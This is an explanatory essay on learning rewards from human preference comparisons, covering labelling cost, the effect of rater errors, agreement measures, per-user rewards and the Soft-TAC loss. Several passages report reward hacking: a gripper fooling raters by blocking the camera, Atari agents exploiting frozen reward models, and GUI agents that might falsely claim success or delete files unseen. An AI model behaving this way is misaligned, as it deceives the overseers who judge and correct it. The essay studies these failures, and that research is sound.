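The labels that users gave to each attempt may be more useful. They cover about 4,400 attempts and rate each one on its own, so a judge could learn from them when to reject both agents. Unlike a script, such a judge would reflect what the user wanted. But agents from 2024 and 2025 made these attempts, and a stronger policy in training would reach screens and make mistakes that few of the labels cover.

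## What comparisons cost and how labelling errors reach the reward

The 2017 contractors took about 4 seconds to compare two short clips, so 700 comparisons would take about 47 minutes at that pace. If each pair consists of two five-minute episodes, watched one after the other, 700 comparisons take about 117 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

Producing the episodes also takes time. Short clips need almost no extra work, because software cuts them from trajectories the policy already produces in training. The two clips can start from different situations, since Christiano and colleagues didn't assume that they could reset the simulator to a chosen state. But to compare two whole attempts fairly, both must start from the same point. For 700 pairs, the agent has to make 1,400 attempts, which takes another 117 hours. If a person takes one minute to put a robot's objects back after each attempt,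 that adds 23 hours. Software can restore a virtual desktop from a saved copy, and 20 copies running at once would finish in about six hours, so for GUI agents most of the time is spent watching the attempts.

Each label also contains little information. Ibarz and colleagues count about 750 labels an hour for short clips and estimate that these labels provide only a few hundred bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A rater who watches five-minute episodes one after the other gives six labels an hour, which provide at most about six bits if there are no ties. Playing both recordings side by side would double the hourly rate, but the rater would probably miss more.

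### Random mistakes shrink the score gaps

Raters sometimes press the wrong button or look away at the wrong moment. Suppose such mistakes flip a fraction e of the labels, regardless of what the clips show. If a share p of the labels would favour clip A without mistakes, the observed share is

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Suppose clip A would be preferred in a share p = 0.95 of comparisons without labelling mistakes, and mistakes flip a share e = 0.1 of the labels. The observed share preferring A is then p′ = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits this share exactly has a score gap of log(0.86/0.14) = 1.82 between the clips. Without mistakes, the gap would be log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Clip A still scores higher, as it would for any e below one half, because p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

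Larger gaps shrink proportionally more. For a more obvious pair with p = 0.999, the gap falls from 6.91 to 2.19. It was 2.3 times as large as the first gap before the mistakes, but is only 1.2 times as large after them. The observed share can't exceed 0.9, so the gap can't exceed 2.20, however obvious the better clip is. The reward model still ranks the attempts correctly but loses much of the difference between better and far better. A robot needs that difference to decide whether finishing its task is worth the risk of breaking a drawer.

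Mistakes also increase the number of labels needed. If raters are almost evenly split on a pair, a 10% flip rate shrinks the gap between the two options' shares of the votes to 80% of its size, so detecting the gap takes about 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many labels.

The Bradley-Terry model already expects contradictory labels on close pairs, but it treats them as nearly impossible on obvious ones. When the predicted probability for A is 0.95, a label for B pushes on the score gap 19 times as hard as a label for A. Christiano and colleagues argue that people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. Their reward model therefore assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Ibarz and colleagues use the same allowance and write it as

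adjusted probability = 0.9P + 0.05

Half of random answers are correct by chance, so this is the formula above with e = 0.05. If mistakes flip 5% of the labels, the adjusted model recovers the full gap of 2.94, while an unadjusted one fits 2.25. If they flip 10%, the adjusted model recovers only 2.20. The adjustment also limits the effect of a single mistake. On the pair with P = 0.999, it reduces the slope of the loss for a wrong label from almost 1 to about 0.02.

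Ibarz and colleagues measured mistake rates of 5 to 10% in their contractors' labels on Atari clips. To test the effect, they trained agents on labels from a program that deliberately flipped some of its answers. Mistake rates in this range did little harm in most of the nine games, but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips contain no points and count as ties. With so few informative labels, each wrong one is probably more damaging.

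Even perfect labels would not record how much better one clip is than the other. A program that always picks the clip with more points gives the same label for 11 points against 10 as for 100 against 10. The reward model can learn that the second gap is larger only if other pairs happen to link these scores.

The B-Pref benchmark simulates teachers with other imperfections. Some give more weight to the end of a clip, and others skip pairs or declare ties when the clips are too similar. Unlike random mistakes, the errors caused by overweighting the end of a clip all favour the same kind of behaviour.

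### Systematic errors can reverse the order

The derivation assumed the same error rate for every pair. But some clips mislead most raters, like those in which OpenAI's gripper blocked the camera and only appeared to grasp. Suppose 80% of labels favour such a fake grasp over a real one. The fitted reward for the real grasp minus that for the fake one is then log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so the fake grasp scores higher. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes this wrong estimate more precise.

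Raters of GUI agents could make similar errors. They might prefer a short attempt that stopped too early, or one that ended with a confident report of success. They might also miss a deleted file because the replay never shows its folder.

A low average error rate offers little protection against a policy learning faulty behaviour. Suppose 5% of pairs involve a hidden fault, and raters get 80% of those wrong and all the others right. The overall error rate is 4%, lower than in the random example. But training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so the policy may learn to produce the hidden fault in most of its attempts.

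The human labels that Ibarz and colleagues collected led to several errors of this kind. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the player died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This was meant to encourage exploration, but the agent got stuck repeating fruitless movements.

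The annotators chose these labels deliberately, judging by a goal of their own. Their guidance may have helped in Beamrider, the only game where human labels worked better than synthetic ones. Human labels worked clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about as well in most of the other games.

An agent can exploit a reward model even when the labels contain no mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful runs with synthetic labels and trained new agents on them from scratch. No game improved significantly, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. As with the 2017 Pong agent, the agents failed because labelling had stopped. The team saw no lasting exploitation when labelling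 continued during training.

### What agreement rates measure

Most tasks where people want a learned reward have no hand-coded reward to check the labels against, but researchers can measure how often raters agree. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that call software tools and leave a text record rather than a screen recording. Two annotators independently chose the better of two whole trajectories in 291 pairs. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests properly, 0.75 for recovering from errors and 0.71 for complex planning. Agreement on preferences in Computer Agent Arena was similar, at 0.72 on a related measure.

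We can convert these figures into approximate error rates. If one trajectory is truly better, each annotator errs independently at rate e, and both answers are equally common, then κ = (1 − 2e)². A κ of 0.86 corresponds to an error rate of about 4%, and 0.71 to about 8%, close to the 5 to 10% in Atari.

Ordinary pairs probably produce more disagreement than those in the tool-use study. Language models had assigned the original labels in that study, and the team discarded cases that the models still marked as ambiguous after a second review. The annotators also had detailed criteria for each type of task.

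Agreement between raters can't reveal an error they share. Two people who watch the same misleading camera view will agree and both be wrong. Adding a second camera view, or a list of the files that changed, would be more useful than adding another rater.

### When people want different things

Labellers can disagree without anyone making an error. Suppose 70% of users want a delivery robot to drive fast and 30% want it to drive slowly. Pooled labels favour the fast robot 70% of the time, as if everyone wanted speed and 30% of the labels were mistakes. A correction for random errors would discard the minority's preference. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only if the dataset records who gave each label.

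Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, fit a separate reward model to each user's comparisons. In their experiments, the users are programs with different target speeds for two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In half the tests, the users also have different targets for energy use or jumping height. A user's satisfaction ranges from 0 to 1 and falls as the robot's behaviour moves away from that user's target.

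An accurate reward model didn't guarantee a satisfied user, because some rewards were much harder to optimise than others. An untrained HalfCheetah can learn to move slowly, but for users who wanted a speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 even with 3.2 million training steps instead of 1.2 million.

The CurriPO method uses policies trained for easy users as starting points for harder ones. It saves each policy and scores it with every user's reward model. It then considers only the users whom at least one saved policy already serves reasonably well, picks the one who is served worst, and continues training from the policy that suits that user best. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that their reward model scores highest.

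With 12 users, average satisfaction with CurriPO was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best alternative in each test. For 100 users, CurriPO needed 1.6 hours of training, compared with 22 hours for training a separate policy for each user.

Kim and Choi repeated the tests with B-Pref's simulated labelling errors. With 100 users, average satisfaction over the four tests fell from 0.38 to 0.35 for CurriPO and from 0.26 to 0.23 for separate training. This may understate the effect of errors, because they trained every reward model until it agreed with at least 90% of held-out error-free labels, which real users don't provide.

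Training a separate reward model for each user also multiplies the labelling time. If 100 users each made 700 comparisons at 4 seconds per comparison, each would spend 47 minutes, for a total of 78 hours. If each comparison required watching two five-minute episodes, each user would need 117 hours.

### Demonstrations and groups of clips

Demonstrations can supply some of the labels. In one set of experiments, Ibarz and colleagues paired clips of the early agent with clips of an expert player and automatically ranked the expert's clip higher. This added 1,000 labels to the first 500 without a rater having to compare the clips. The extra labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent struggles to find points by itself. They hurt performance in Breakout because the expert hadn't used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall of bricks. Counting all their uses,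 including training the first policy, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

A rater can also judge many clips at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that clusters similar clips of a robot and arranges them in a circular chart. The user selects two groups, removes any clips that don't fit, and picks the better group. Software turns this choice into pairs. For example, a choice between groups of five and eight clips gives eight pairs, enough to include every clip at least once. The team first tried using all possible pairs, 40 in this example, but policies trained on them often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

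In tests on six simulated tasks, with a program simulating the user, policies trained this way earned 69% higher normalised returns than policies trained on ordinary pairs. Part of this gain came from having more labels, on average 690 instead of 400. With equal numbers of labels, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, and group comparisons chosen by the software, without the user exploring the chart, did worse than ordinary pairs.

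This suggests that each pair from a group choice is less informative than a separately chosen pair, presumably because many of the pairs in a group choice are alike. Choosing which groups to compare seems to matter more. But the simulated user chose groups by their true rewards, covering the range from bad to good evenly. A person can only approximate this.

Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning then tried both interfaces on the Hopper robot, labelling for 21 minutes with each. They produced 86.7% more preference pairs with groups, and 10.8% of these contradicted the hand-coded reward, compared with 12.8% with the other interface. Policies trained on the group labels earned 61% more reward on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with only ten participants. Participants found the group interface more mentally demanding.

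The saving depends on labellers seeing what a group of clips shows at a glance, so it would probably be much smaller for five-minute desktop recordings. These would also be harder to cluster, because two recordings can look alike but end with different files deleted, whereas the robot clips could be grouped by joint angles and positions.

### Reasons attached to choices

A rater who has watched two long attempts usually knows why one was better, but a plain comparison doesn't record the reason. For *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of a simulated off-road robot driving to a goal. For each pair, the rater picked the better route and also selected reasons, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness.

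The reward model has one output for the reward and another that predicts the reasons. Both use the same internal layer, so learning to predict "safe clearance" should make that layer represent distance to obstacles, which the reward output can then use. The policy's reward is the hand-coded task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward.

The team also tried regularisation, adding a term to the loss that penalises large rewards and sudden changes between steps. Three annotators then chose between routes from different policies without knowing which policy had produced each route. The table gives the results for each weight on the regularisation term.

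| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred in blind test, 0.1 | Preferred in blind test, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons with regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to comparisons alone clearly helped, especially in the blind test. But regularisation did at least as well without extra work from raters, and adding reasons to it raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other. The robot succeeded in 67.5% of trials with the hand-coded reward alone, and a reward learned only from comparisons did not improve that rate. Nayak and colleagues don't report how long it took to select reasons, so it is hard to tell whether that time would have been better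 spent on more comparisons.

### Scoring a reward by its agreement with people

People can also use comparisons to check a hand-written reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how well the reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is Kendall's τ, the measure used in the RynnValue and Robometer tests, with a correction for ties. For example, if a reward agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs and disagrees on the other 3, its TAC is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

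Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether this score helps people write rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of clips, and each participant saw 15 of them. All participants could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the TAC.

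Agents trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for the other five participants. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, the same as if one participant's agent had landed in every trial and the other four had never landed. The participants who saw the TAC also reported a 30% lower workload.

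Tuning was still laborious, with an average of 44 adjustments even with the TAC, so the team turned the score into a loss for training a reward model. With y = 1 if the person prefers A and y = −1 if they prefer B, the Soft-TAC loss is

loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(α(R(A) − R(B)))

The constant α sets how sharply the loss responds to the score gap. For any given gap, a right label and a wrong one produce equally large gradients in opposite directions, so the more common label determines the direction of the net update. With cross-entropy, a wrong label on an obvious pair produces a much larger gradient than a right one.

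Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, random errors don't change which reward minimises the loss, provided the error rate is below one half on every pair. This guarantee doesn't cover the camera example, where 80% of labels were wrong. The loss also doesn't measure how much better one attempt is than another, because it keeps widening the gap between their rewards even when the labels are split.

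Agents trained on rewards that Soft-TAC learned from the researcher's 148 comparisons landed on the pad in 70% of trials, compared with 50% for cross-entropy. The difference wasn't statistically significant over ten training runs. Agents trained on the game's own hand-coded reward landed on the pad in every trial. Soft-TAC was also slightly but not significantly better on Reacher and Hopper, with labels derived from human ratings.

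Soft-TAC had a clear advantage over cross-entropy in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where the team ranked recordings by lap time instead of asking people which they preferred. The learned reward had a single adjustable weight, for progress along the track. Cross-entropy set it to 0.5, and the fastest laps averaged 278 seconds, compared with 271 seconds when Soft-TAC set it to 7.0. Cross-entropy was held back by pairs that the simple reward ranked wrongly, not by human mistakes. Those pairs pulled strongly on the weight and cancelled the pull of the pairs that the reward ranked correctly.
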